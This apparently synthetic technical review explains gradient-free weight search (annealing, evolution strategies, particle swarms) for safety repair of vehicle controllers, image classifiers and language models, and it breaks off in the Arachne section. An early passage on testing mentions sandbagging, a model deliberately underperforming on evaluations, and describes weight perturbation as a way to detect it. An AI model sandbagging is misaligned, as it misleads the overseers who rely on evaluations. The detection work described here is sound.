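# Gradient-free search over model weights as a tool for safety correction

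## Changing a trained network without gradients: the methods and terms

Gradient-free search over weights is a family of methods for changing a trained neural network by trial and selection. An algorithm makes copies of the network, randomly changes the numbers inside each copy, scores every copy on a test, and keeps or combines the copies that score well. Ordinary training instead uses calculus to work out how the score would respond to a small change in each number, then changes all the numbers together. Gradient-free search is attractive partly because the test can be anything that returns a number. Evolution strategies date from the 1960s, simulated annealing from the early 1980s, and particle swarms from the 1990s, but the use of these methods to correct unsafe controllers, classifiers and language models is more recent.

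### Weights, objectives and gradients

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour. A small vehicle controller may have about a thousand weights, while a large language model may have many billions. The symbol θ stands for the list of all the weights.

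Improving the weights requires an objective, a single number F(θ) that measures how well the network performs with weights θ. Different fields call it reward, fitness or energy. A loss is an objective with the sign reversed, so lower is better. A safety objective for a vehicle could be the share of starting positions from which it avoids a collision. For a language model, it could be the unsafe rate (lower is better), which is the share of responses to harmful requests that a specified judge marks as giving harmful help.

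The gradient ∇F(θ) is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope measures how fast the objective rises when that weight rises a little. Gradient methods repeat the step θ ← θ + α∇F(θ), where the learning rate α is a small positive number. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network, which is why nearly all training uses it. But it needs a lot of memory because it stores intermediate results. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, measured memory use up to twelve times that of running the model.

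Backpropagation also needs a usable slope at every step between the weights and the score, and many natural scores don't have one. Accuracy, for example, counts correct answers. A tiny change to one weight usually changes no answers, so the slope is zero. Where an answer does change between right and wrong, accuracy jumps and has no slope. Other scores come from a simulator or a human judge, which can't be differentiated through. All of these are called "non-differentiable objectives".

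### Repair, fine-tuning and testing

Repair means changing an already trained network to remove specified faulty behaviour while keeping its other behaviour. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a healthcare robot that must reach a patient's bed soon after an alarm. The robot succeeds from almost everywhere but loiters if it starts in the kitchen. An engineer can adjust the weights until the kitchen runs succeed, but the same weights steer the robot in every other room, so the change may break runs from the living room. Lu and colleagues therefore try to fix as many failing starting states as possible, under the constraint that every starting state that worked before still works. The unrepaired controller meets this constraint, so a solution always exists, even if it repairs nothing.

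For classifiers, the specification is usually a set of examples. In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) use some inputs that the network gets wrong and some that it must continue to get right. They argue that plain retraining is too imprecise for this because its loss usually tracks overall accuracy, so fixing some errors can introduce others. In *Safe-by-Repair*, Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021) describe a similar problem with controllers, where repeated retraining can cycle, each round securing one safety property but undoing another. Their method belongs to a separate line of work that uses logic solvers or convex optimisation to compute the new weights from a formal specification, and that typically restricts the architecture or the layers that may change.

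Fine-tuning is broader than repair because it trains an existing model further towards a general aim, such as refusing harmful requests, rather than correcting a list of individual faults. In testing, the tester makes the same random changes to the weights, measures how performance changes, and discards the altered copies. One use is to detect sandbagging, in which a model strategically performs below its ability on an evaluation.

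Drift, the distance the weights or outputs have moved from the starting model, matters in both repair and fine-tuning. Small drift in the weights does not guarantee small drift in behaviour. Santa Cruz and colleagues point out that changing even a few neurons generally affects a network's response across its whole input space.

### The search methods

*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) defines black-box optimisation as search in which the only information available is the scores of the points tried. The effort of a search is therefore naturally measured by the number of scores computed. The paper also gives a general loop: draw candidates from a probability distribution, score them, adjust the distribution, and repeat. Here, a candidate is usually a copy of the network with weights θ + σε, where ε contains an independent draw from a standard normal distribution for each weight, and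 the standard deviation σ sets the size of the noise.

Random search does not make the adjustment. It draws N perturbations, computes F(θ + σε₁) through F(θ + σε_N), and keeps the copy with the highest score. The copies can run in parallel. The search can move no further from θ than a single perturbation.

Simulated annealing follows one point through many small changes. The name comes from the slow cooling of metals, and the method has a "temperature" τ that falls as the search goes on:

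1. Perturb the current weights: θ′ = θ + σε.
2. Compute the change in score: Δ = F(θ′) − F(θ).
3. If Δ is zero or positive, move to θ′. If Δ is negative, move to θ′ with probability exp(Δ/τ) and otherwise stay.
4. Multiply τ by a cooling factor between 0 and 1, and go back to step 1.

At τ = 0.1, the search accepts a drop of 0.1 in the score 37% of the time. At τ = 0.01 it accepts the same drop about once in 22,000 tries. Early on, the search can therefore leave a local optimum, a point that beats its neighbours but not more distant points, and later it almost only climbs. (Lu and colleagues print the exponent with a minus sign, which would give a "probability" above 1 for every worse point. The form above is the correct one for maximising.)

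Particle swarm optimisation moves several candidates at once. Each particle i has a position xᵢ, which is one full setting of the weights under repair, and a velocity vᵢ. The algorithm stores the best position pᵢ that each particle has visited and the best position g that any particle has visited. In every round it scores all the particles, updates these records and applies the following rule, given here in the version of Sohn and colleagues:

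vᵢ ← χ·(vᵢ + u₁(pᵢ − xᵢ) + u₂(g − xᵢ)), then xᵢ ← xᵢ + vᵢ

The factors u₁ and u₂ are fresh random numbers between zero and a fixed bound, and the constant χ damps the motion to keep the particles from diverging. Each particle keeps some of its momentum while the two difference terms pull it towards the best points found so far. As the particles gather around g, these terms shrink and the swarm settles, but not necessarily on the best point in the search space.

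Evolution strategies (ES) use the whole population to compute one step:

1. Draw N perturbations ε₁ to ε_N.
2. Score each perturbed copy F(θ + σε_n).
3. Subtract the mean of the N scores from each score and divide by their standard deviation. The results are the normalised scores R_n.
4. Update the weights: θ ← θ + α·(1/N)·Σ R_n ε_n.

The update moves the weights towards the perturbations of copies that score above average and away from those of copies that score below it. The new network therefore contains a weighted blend of all the noise, not the noise of any single copy. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this form to language models. An earlier version, in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017), replaces the scores with their ranks, so that one extreme score cannot dominate the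 step, and evaluates every ε together with its mirror image −ε. Both versions regenerate the same "random" numbers from a short seed, so processors need to exchange only seeds and scores and don't have to store a list of noise as long as the network.

CMA-ES, a well-known related method, also learns the shape of the noise. It moves the centre of the search to a weighted average of the best candidates, and adapts both the step size and a covariance matrix that describes which weights should change together. For a network of a thousand weights, that matrix has about half a million distinct entries, so the method suits small problems. Evolutionary search over prompts or program code is a different field because it changes the text a model receives or writes, not its weights.

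Zeroth-order methods estimate a slope from differences between scores and then take ordinary optimisation steps. The usual two-point estimate, for a loss L, works as follows:

1. Draw one random direction z.
2. Compute the loss at θ + σz and at θ − σz.
3. Form the estimate ĝ = z·[L(θ + σz) − L(θ − σz)]/(2σ).
4. Update the weights: θ ← θ − αĝ.

Each step needs only two runs of the model on the same batch of data. Malladi and colleagues regenerate z from a seed in the same way, which reduces the memory needed to that of running the model. However, each step moves along a single random line, so the steps follow the true slope only on average. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same two-point formula to the safety training of language models in *Aligned but Fragile*. They note that it usually needs more steps than ordinary gradient training, partly because of the variance of the estimate.

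ES and zeroth-order methods differ little. If an evolution strategy uses one mirrored pair and raw scores, and keeps the factor 1/σ that Qiu and colleagues absorb into the learning rate, its update is exactly the two-point estimate. In practice, ES papers tend to use dozens of copies or more per step and score them with a reward, while zeroth-order papers tend to use one pair and a loss.

### How noise creates a slope

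It may seem odd that averaging noise can yield a direction when the objective has no gradient. The explanation is that these methods climb a different function, the average score of the perturbed copies:

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

*Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this formula and notes that J has usable gradients even where F has none. The derivation, which *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) also follows, uses the log-likelihood trick. Shifting θ does not alter the score of any particular perturbed copy. It only alters how often the noise produces that copy. The density of the copies is a bell curve around θ, and the slope of its logarithm with respect to θ is ε/σ, so

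∇J(θ) = (1/σ)·E[F(θ + σε)·ε]

The formula uses only values of the score F, not its derivatives. The ES update estimates the right-hand side with a sample average.

A network with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose that the test is pass/fail: the score is 1 if θ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The current weight is θ = 0. The gradient of the score is zero, and gradient ascent never moves. With noise of σ = 1, however, about 16% of the perturbed copies land above 1 and pass. All the passing copies have a large positive ε, so the weighted average points upwards, and the smoothed score has a slope of 0.24. The noise level decides whether this works:

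| Noise σ | Share of copies that pass | Slope of the smoothed score at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 46% | 0.04 |

With σ = 0.1, practically no copy passes, so all the scores are identical and the normalised scores give the search no information. With σ = 10, nearly half the copies pass, but the pass rate depends so little on the exact value of θ that the slope is almost flat again. Smoothing therefore helps only when the noise is large enough that some copies behave differently. In a real network, noise of that size may also damage everything else the network does.

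Simulated annealing, by contrast, accepts every move on the same plateau because Δ is zero there, so it follows a random walk. With steps of σ = 0.1, about half of such walks cross the threshold within 250 steps. That is tolerable with one weight but far less promising with a million, where most directions don't help.

The smoothed objective also has a different optimum from the original. At a weight just above 1, the network passes, but about half of its perturbed copies fail. ES therefore keeps increasing the weight, and by θ = 3, with σ = 1, about 98% of the copies pass. The resulting network can still pass after small changes to its weights, but it has also drifted further than the test required.

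### Policy gradients, and when the reward does not matter

Malladi and colleagues write that backpropagation cannot optimise non-differentiable criteria such as human preference scores or safety standards. This is true of backpropagation directly through the score, but reinforcement learning routinely optimises such criteria with a gradient method, the policy gradient.

A policy is a rule for choosing outputs, and many policies, including ordinary language models, give each possible output a probability π(a; θ). The average reward over sampled outputs then changes smoothly with θ, because the weights change the probabilities even though the reward of each output is fixed. Its gradient is

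∇E[R] = E[R(a)·∇log π(a; θ)]

This method samples outputs, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. It needs the derivative of each output's probability, but not of its score. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. When the model refuses 20% of the time, the slope of the average reward with respect to θ is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, even though the reward jumps between 0 and 1 like the pass/fail test above. However, if the model refuses only once in a million tries, a sample of a thousand responses will almost certainly contain no refusal to reinforce.

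Salimans and colleagues present policy gradients and ES as closely related. Both smooth the problem by adding noise, and both weight the slope of a log-probability by the score, but the policy gradient adds the noise to the actions and ES adds it to the weights. As a result, they behave differently on long tasks. The log-probability of a sequence of T actions is a sum of T terms, so the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to T, while the matching term for ES does not depend on T. Practitioners can reduce the variance of the policy gradient by discounting later rewards or by training a second model to predict them, at the risk of biasing the estimate.

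The policy-gradient method most often compared with ES on language models is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them, and reinforces each response according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. This comparison replaces the separate value model that PPO, an older method, usually trains to predict the score. The normalisation resembles step 3 of ES, except that GRPO compares responses from one set of weights, while ES compares different sets of weights. Qiu and colleagues also remove randomness from the responses in ES by having each perturbed copy always output its most probable next word, so any difference in score comes from the weights.

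A non-differentiable policy is therefore a much stronger reason for gradient-free search than a non-differentiable reward. A policy is non-differentiable when the network contains steps that have no derivative. Salimans and colleagues mention hard attention, in which the network selects one part of its input, and networks with very low-precision weights, where gradient estimates can be biased. *Zeroth-Order Actor-Critic* (2022) notes that ES in general also applies to non-differentiable policies, because its estimate uses only the total return of each run. In ordinary language models, the probability of every response has a gradient, so the reason to search over weights has to be that the search needs fewer computing resources or produces a different kind of change.

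## Repairing small vehicle controllers: an underwater vehicle and a tractor

Small vehicle controllers are the easiest place to test whether searching over weights takes less computation than gradient methods or produces a different kind of repair. They have few weights, a simulator can score a changed copy within seconds, and an engineer can state exactly what counts as a failure. Lu and colleagues designed Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR) for the problem described above, in which a repair must not cause failures from any starting state where the controller already succeeds. Their main test case is an unmanned underwater vehicle that follows a pipe. A November 2026 study of a tractor compares blind search with language models that propose new weights on the same budget, a comparison Lu and colleagues did not make.

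### Scoring a run along the pipe

The underwater vehicle comes from a challenge problem posed by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It moves at about half a metre per second and scans a pipe from a distance. Every second, the controller receives the vehicle's heading relative to the pipe and its distance from the pipe, and returns a turning angle. The controller has two hidden layers of 32 units each. Counting one bias per unit, it has (2 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 32 + 32) + (32 + 1) = 1,185 weights.

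The vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for 30 seconds. Lu and colleagues write this rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Besides a verdict of true or false, STL gives each run a robustness score, which measures how clearly the run kept or broke the rule. If y is the distance in metres, the score for the pipe rule is

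ρ = the minimum, over all times t from 0 to 30 s, of the smaller of (y_t − 10) and (50 − y_t)

A run whose closest approach is 10.3 m scores 0.3, while one that dips to 9.8 m scores −0.2, however well the rest of the run went. If a rule requires something to happen eventually, the formula takes the maximum over time instead of the minimum.

With this grading, a controller that misses by 10 cm scores better than one that misses by 20 cm, so the search avoids the pass/fail plateau described in the previous section.

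### Protecting what already works

The vehicle can start anywhere between 12 and 22 m from the pipe, with a heading between 10 and 30 degrees. Lu and colleagues divide this range into 2,000 regions, each 0.1 m by 1 degree. For each region, they use Verisig, a program for verifying neural controllers, to try to prove that every start leads to a successful run. Verisig's approximations are conservative, so it may fail to find a proof even when every start would succeed. They also simulate 100 random starts from each region.

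Before the repair, Verisig could prove 141 regions safe. It found no proof for another 963, but none of the simulated runs in them failed. The remaining 896 regions each contained at least one failing run. The faults were small, with the worst run in a failing region crossing the line by 24 cm on average.

ISAR protects the 141 proved regions and works on the 896 failing ones:

1. Sort the failing regions by average robustness and take the one closest to success.
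2. Run up to 100 steps of simulated annealing on it, adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to every weight at each step.
3. Reject any candidate under which even one sampled run from a protected region fails.
4. If the weights have changed, simulate all the failing regions again. Move every region that now passes on all 100 starts to the protected list, and return to step 1.
5. At the end, run Verisig on all the regions again.

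The annealing maximises an "energy" with two parts:

e(θ) = (average robustness of the failing runs) + λ · (average of the logarithm of robustness over the protected runs)

The balance factor λ was 1 in the experiments. The second part is a log barrier, a standard device in constrained optimisation. A logarithm is almost flat for large inputs and falls steeply as the input nears zero, so a drop in a protected run's margin from 0.2 m to 0.1 m lowers this part of the score as much as a drop from 10 m to 5 m. This pushes the search away from weights that leave protected runs close to failure. Since negative numbers have no logarithm, Lu and colleagues give failed runs a fixed low value, such as −1,000.

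The barrier alone would protect very little. The average covers 14,100 sampled runs from the 141 regions, so a single run that starts to fail lowers it by only about 1,000/14,100 = 0.07. At the starting temperature, annealing accepts a loss of that size 93% of the time. The protected runs therefore depend on the separate check in step 3 to keep working, while the barrier preserves their margins.

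The starting temperature was τ = 1, with a cooling factor of 0.95 per step. Under the correct acceptance rule, exp(Δ/τ) for a negative Δ, a candidate that lowers the energy by 0.5 (half a metre) is at first accepted with probability 0.61. After 50 steps the temperature is 0.077 and the probability is about 0.0015. Half a metre is twice the size of the typical fault, so the early steps of each round are close to a random walk within the limits set by the safety check, and the later steps accept almost only improvements. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025), an extended journal version, repeats the conference paper's misprinted sign. A program that followed the printed rule, with the probability capped at 1, would accept every worse candidate that passed the safety check.

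### What the repair achieved

The second test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car must reach the top of a hill within 110 seconds. The car is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Its controller has two layers of 16 units, with 337 weights in total, and its starting states are divided into 900 regions. The table gives the number of regions of each type. "Without protection" means annealing with neither the log barrier nor the safety check.

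| Controller | Proved safe | No proof, no failure found | Failing | Failing regions repaired | Proved regions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, original | 141 | 963 | 896 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 141 | 963 | 896 | 0 | 0 |
| Annealing without protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 730 (81.4%) | 9 |
| ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 730 (81.4%) | 0 |
| Mountain Car, original | 366 | 11 | 523 | – | – |
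| Gradient ascent | 366 | 11 | 523 | 0 | 0 |
| Annealing without protection | 485 | 52 | 363 | 189 (36.1%) | 29 |
| ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 123 (23.5%) | 0 |

On the underwater vehicle, protection did not reduce the number of repaired regions. It also improved the margins slightly, as the worst sampled score per region rose from an average of 1.49 to 4.51 with ISAR's protection and to 4.27 without it. On Mountain Car, protection reduced the number of repairs by about a third. Lu and colleagues explain in the journal version that a harder task requires more dissimilar behaviour from different starting states, which sharpens the conflict between them.

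The totals also show that "lost" means different things in the two tests. After unprotected annealing, the underwater vehicle had 166 failing regions, which equals the 896 original ones minus the 730 repaired. No new region failed, so the nine lost regions lost their proof without showing a failing run. On Mountain Car, 363 regions failed, of which 334 had failed originally, so 29 were new failures. Only 11 of these could have come from the unproved group, so at least 18 previously proved regions now had failing runs.

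The same arithmetic shows a gap in ISAR's own protection. On Mountain Car, ISAR repaired 123 of 523 failing regions, which should leave 400, but the table lists 410. Ten regions with no known failure before the repair must therefore contain failures after it. ISAR lost no proved region, so these ten must be among the 11 that had neither a proof nor a known failure. Lu and colleagues note that ISAR neither protects nor repairs such regions. An engineer who wants them protected would have to add them to the protected list by hand, which the algorithm allows.

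A region counts as "repaired" if 100 random starts from it all succeeded, which is weaker than a proof. At 95% confidence, up to about 3% of the region could still lead to failure. Verisig could prove only 173 of the 2,000 underwater regions after the repair, 32 more than before. The formal guarantee therefore covers under 9% of the underwater vehicle's starting range, compared with just over half for Mountain Car.

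ISAR needed seven rounds on the underwater vehicle, so it tried at most 700 candidates. Even if it had accepted them all, a typical weight would have moved by only about 0.01 × √700 = 0.26. Each round took about 181 seconds of annealing and 50 seconds of re-simulation. In the journal version, Lu and colleagues report total repair times of 1,560 seconds for the underwater vehicle and 360 for Mountain Car, compared with 27 and 15 seconds without protected runs. Simulating the protected runs again for every candidate therefore takes up nearly all of the repair time.

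Verification is even slower. In the conference experiments, Verisig took an average of 233 seconds per region for the underwater vehicle and 1,960 seconds for Mountain Car. On the 40 processors that Lu and colleagues used, one pass over all the regions takes roughly 3 hours for the underwater vehicle and 12 hours for Mountain Car, so ISAR runs the verifier only before and after the search. The search does not guarantee that a protected region will pass the final check, although every one did in these two tests.

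The journal version also shows that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of annealing steps, samples per region and time steps per run, and with the square of both the number of regions and the width of the network's layers. The derivation holds the number of annealing steps fixed, so it accounts for the computation needed to score a larger network, but not for any extra candidates the search may need to find a good one.

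### The comparison with gradient methods

Gradient ascent repaired nothing in either test. Lu and colleagues attribute this to local optima, which annealing can escape, but their tests show only that gradient ascent failed with a softened robustness score, three step sizes (0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001) and their rule for accepting new controllers. They softened the score because the original contains minima and maxima. The softened version has a gradient everywhere, but this gradient can point in a different direction from the slope of the real score. They accepted a new controller only if no protected run's score fell below zero, and at least one did at every step size.

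The steps failed because they broke protected runs, which is different from reaching a local optimum, where small steps bring no improvement. The result does not show whether the steps would have improved the failing runs. A short enough step cannot break a run that passes by a clear margin, so an algorithm that kept halving the step until the check passed might have made progress. Other gradient methods handle constraints directly by removing the part of the step that would harm a protected run.

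The acceptance rule may also favour annealing. If the check follows each step, as it does in ISAR, a rejected gradient step leaves the weights unchanged, so the next step is identical. Annealing draws a new random direction after every rejection and has a hundred chances per round. The comparison would then be between one gradient direction, tried at three step lengths, and many random directions. It shows that random proposals work well with a strict accept-or-reject rule, but not that gradients cannot repair this controller.

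The stronger evidence is in the journal version, where Lu and colleagues added reinforcement learning with STL robustness as the reward. They used PPO, the related A2C, and SAC, which explores more widely. All three differentiate through the controller. With a training tool called STLGym, A2C repaired 81.3% of the failing underwater regions and PPO repaired 69.5%. With a variant that gives the controller an extra input about its situation during training, A2C repaired 70.5% and PPO 80.2%. Gradient methods can therefore repair almost as much of this controller as ISAR. But both algorithms lost some of the proved regions, mostly those farthest from the failing starts used in training.

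On Mountain Car, SAC repaired 23.9% or 27.3% of the failing regions, slightly more than ISAR, while A2C repaired about 11% and PPO 6.5%. But with STLGym, SAC lost the proof for 89.1% of the regions that had one. Two methods that imitate a conventional planning controller repaired 4.8% and 6.7% of the failing regions and lost the proof for around 90% of the proved ones, though they had only two successful example runs to learn from.

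None of the competing methods protected working states, so the experiments compare a protected search with unprotected training. The ablation in the table suggests that protection makes most of the difference, since annealing without it also loses proved regions. Neither paper includes a test of reinforcement learning with the same accept-or-reject check after each update. Without that test, the fact that ISAR lost no proved regions is stronger evidence for the check than for annealing.

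### Other routes to a repaired controller

Several controller repair methods since 2024 don't search over weights. *MORTAR* (2024) corrects a controller's actions while the machine is running but leaves the faulty weights unchanged, so the error returns wherever someone reuses the network without the corrector. Lu and colleagues also tested a run-time override, in which a planner takes over when it predicts a violation. On the underwater vehicle, it prevented failure in 26.6% of the failing starts but caused failure in 4.9% of the successful ones. On Mountain Car, it wrongly intervened in 41.8% of the successful starts because its predictions over 110 time steps were poor. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* covers the case where no model of the vehicle's dynamics is available, and repairs the controller together with the function meant to certify its safety.

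Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) challenge ISAR most directly in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. They criticise methods that do not use the verifier during the repair and can offer a guarantee only afterwards. Their method, ReachECO, starts from the failed proof. It computes which states the vehicle could reach, finds where that set touches an unsafe state, and steps backwards in time until it finds a point where a different action would have avoided the unsafe state. It then changes the action only for that small cell of the state space.

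In a cruise-control test, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. It took 19 seconds on average, using only a definition of which states count as a collision and trying only full braking as the new action. Fine-tuning with STLGym for 200,000 steps did not make any controller 100% safe, even in simulation. In another test, 1,000 simulated runs of a car controller showed no unsafe behaviour, but the verifier found a possible violation after three time steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and obtained the proof in 42 seconds. The violation may have been a false alarm caused by the verifier's conservative estimates, but it may also have been a rare fault that sampling missed, and ISAR's estimate of a "repaired" region relies on the same kind of sampling.

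These guarantees depend on a controller that divides the state space into finitely many cells and assigns one action to each. The method of Santa Cruz and colleagues also needs its own architecture, and it fixes one counterexample at a time. ISAR works on any network that a simulator can run, and it can return a partial repair when a complete one does not exist. Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the main unsolved problem for their approach.

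### A tractor with a slower steering actuator

ISAR's experiments do not show how good random noise is as a source of new weights, because the only other method tested under the same check was gradient ascent. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) provides a comparison on a fixed budget. It studies a research tractor at the Technical University of Munich, steered by a network with 253 weights. Every 0.05 seconds the network receives the path ahead, the wheel angle and its own recent commands, and returns a steering rate.

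The network was trained with PPO for a different tractor, whose steering had a dead time and a lag of 0.2 seconds each. On the new tractor, these delays are 0.45 and 0.75 seconds. The old controller keeps correcting before its earlier corrections have taken effect, so the tractor swings from side to side. In simulation, it strayed more than 2 m from the path, which counts as a failure, on 352 of 512 test paths.

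The objective J is the typical sideways error in centimetres plus 200 times the share of failed paths, so lower is better. One evaluation means simulating a candidate on 64 paths that are separate from the 512 test paths. Oksanen compared four kinds of proposer, or sources of new weights:

- A gain grid multiplied the network's output by a single number and tried 25 values.
- A (1+1) evolution strategy kept one network and made one perturbed copy at a time, moving to the copy if it scored better. Unlike the population methods described earlier, it does not average over many copies, so it resembles annealing at zero temperature. The noise on each weight was proportional to the weight's size plus a small constant.
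- Two language models, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, read the weights as text and wrote out new ones. They could not run code. After each proposal they received the score, a recording of the worst moment and a list of earlier results.
- PPO continued training the old network for 20 million simulator steps. Instead of J, it maximised a reward computed at every step from the sideways error, the heading error and the steering effort.

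| Proposer | Evaluations | J on the test paths | Failures out of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – | 190.5 | 352 |
| Gain grid | 25 | 97.8 | 170 |
| Evolution strategy, 5 runs | 25 | median 15.4 (9.4–37.9) | 1–28 |
| Evolution strategy, 5 runs | 1,000 | median 10.0 (5.1–10.2) | 1–9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 9.4 | 1 |
| PPO | 20 million steps | 2.8 | 0 |

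With only 25 random tries on 253 weights, every run of the evolution strategy removed more than 90% of the failures. The last few failures matter most in a safety repair, but none of the ten runs removed every failure, even with 1,000 tries.

Oksanen concludes that the language models outperformed gradient-free search, which came close only with 40 times the budget. That holds for the median runs, but the ranges overlap. The best short run of the evolution strategy matched Claude Fable 5.1, and the best long run beat both models on J. The gap is plausible, but it rests on one session with each of the two language models, and these sessions also served to develop the prompt.

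Counting evaluations also makes it hard to compare PPO with the other methods. A path takes 60 seconds at 20 steps per second, so one evaluation on 64 paths uses up to 76,800 simulator steps. The 20 million steps of a PPO run therefore equal about 260 evaluations, which is ten times the language models' budget but only about a quarter of the long evolution strategy's. PPO reached less than a third of the median error of blind search with much less simulation. On a controller that has a usable gradient and a graded reward, gradient-free search had no advantage in accuracy or in data.

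The methods also differed in how much of the old network they kept. GPT-6 Astra multiplied groups of weights by chosen factors. It changed 144 of the 253 weights and set 32 of them to zero, including all those applied to the recent commands. Claude Fable 5.1 set 227 weights to zero and gave new values to the other 25 nonzero weights, in effect replacing the network with a new controller. In a brief later check, Claude Fable 5.2 multiplied weights and set none to zero, so the choice of method does not seem to be fixed even within one model family.

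Replacing the old network is risky under the definition of repair used here, because the objective covers only path tracking and anything else the old network had learned is lost unless a test protects it. Oksanen's design has no protected set. GPT-6 Astra had zero failures, so no working test path broke, but the results for the other methods do not separate old failures from new ones.

Oksanen also started each method from a network with all 253 weights at zero. Both language models wrote controllers that completed every test path. The evolution strategy failed on all 512 paths, even after 1,000 tries. Information about the path passes through four layers of weights before reaching the output, so the effect of a small perturbation is a product of four small numbers. With the initial noise of about 0.005 per weight, the product along any one route is less than a billionth. The tractor therefore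 drives straight whatever the noise, and every candidate gets practically the same score. PPO cannot start from exact zeros either, but with a little noise added to the weights, 86 of its 196 runs ended without a failure. Blind search could not build an ability from scratch in this test, though it can adjust one that is nearly there.

On 12 November 2026 the real tractor drove a 2.8 km test path on a sloping field without intervention, switching between eight controllers. The typical sideways error ranged from 12.6 cm for the network fine-tuned with PPO to 27.8 cm for one written from scratch by Claude Fable 5.1. Pure pursuit, a classical steering rule with one adjustable number, had an error of 18.5 cm. All the controllers strayed from the path at the same places, which suggests that the slope caused much of the error. The field test included no network produced by the evolution strategy,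 so it does not compare informed search with blind search.

### What an informed proposer implies for blind search

The language models' prompt contained the equations of the tractor, the meaning of every input and the structure of the network, while the evolution strategy received only J. Analysis of the steering loop shows why the extra information helped. Scaling all the network's responses equally could make the steering stable but never well damped, which explains the poor result of the gain grid. A good repair had to make the network react less to sideways error and more to the steering angle already commanded. Both models moved in this direction with their first valid proposal, whereas random noise in 253 dimensions mostly moves in directions that do not affect the balance between these two responses.

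Claude Fable 5.1 made ten separate attempts to repair the network without any simulation. All ten identified the delayed steering as the cause, but only two removed every failure, and three made the controller worse. The right direction for the changes was easier to find than the right numbers, which a search can supply. A fair further test would give blind search the same knowledge by letting it adjust only the four or so gains that matter. If that closed the gap, the advantage would lie in the choice of variables, and a language model would be just one way to make that choice.

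The budget of 25 evaluations also leaves out the computation and time needed to generate the proposals. During its repair session, GPT-6 Astra wrote 70,000 tokens (pieces of words) over 16 minutes of total response time, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 197,000 over 42 minutes. Informed proposals are worthwhile when each test is expensive or dangerous, as on a real vehicle. Where a simulator can score a candidate in a second or two, as in ISAR's experiments, hundreds of random tries may well take less time and computation.

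It is uncertain how far the approach extends to larger networks. Oksanen reports that Takehi and colleagues at MIT, who introduced this direct writing of weights as "weight-space programming" in November 2026, had GPT-6 Astra repair a simulated car's controller of 171,664 weights by changing 3.5% of them. However, in a study by Liu and Yang that Oksanen also cites, the same model read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for weight-space programming, found that models can write working controllers from scratch but lack the precision for targeted patches, which are what an engineer needs for safety repair.

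*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) adds that an edit which improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. It also notes that labelled inputs helped the model in the MIT game experiment interpret the weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) proposes that the models first work out a solution in symbols and then express it as weights. Its written networks were fragile under further training, and a single PPO update removed most of one network's success. In Oksanen's work, by contrast, PPO improved the controller that GPT-6 Astra had written from zero. But PPO did worse when it started from the repaired networks than from the original one, so an edit that fixes the behaviour can leave a poorer starting point for training.

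ISAR's protection does not depend on where a candidate comes from. A language model could replace the Gaussian noise in step 2, with the check on protected runs and the final verification unchanged. ISAR would then use the language model's knowledge to choose the direction of each change, and would still reject a complete rewrite if it broke a working starting state.

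## Repairing image classifiers by adjusting a few suspect weights

A search can change every weight of a small vehicle controller at once, but image classifiers have millions of weights. Their repair tools therefore use fault localisation, a technique from software debugging, to find the few weights most likely to be responsible for a failure, and then change only those. Sohn and colleagues first posted Arachne, an early tool of this kind, in 2019. Later tools kept its two stages and mostly changed how they choose the weights or score candidate repairs.

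### Arachne step by step

Arachne needs no new training data beyond the images that revealed the fault. It works as follows:

1. Collect failing inputs (one or five misclassified images in the experiments) and 200 passing inputs, which the network classifies correctly.
2. For each weight leading into the output layer, compute the gradient of the loss on the failing inputs. Keep the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each failing input.
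3. For each remaining weight, compute its forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron that feeds it. Keep only weights that no other weight beats on both gradient and impact. With five failing inputs, about five weights remain.
4. Create 100 particles, each a list of new values for these weights, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole layer.
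5. Run the particle swarm for up to 100 rounds, and stop early after ten rounds without improvement.

The swarm tries to raise this fitness:

fitness = (N_fixed + 1)/(L_fail + 1) + (N_kept + 1)/(L_pass + 1)

N_fixed is the number of failing inputs that the candidate classifies correctly, and N_kept is the number of passing inputs that it still gets right. L_fail and L_pass are the losses on the two sets, and they let the search register progress before any image changes its label. The following counts are invented, with five failing and 200 passing inputs:

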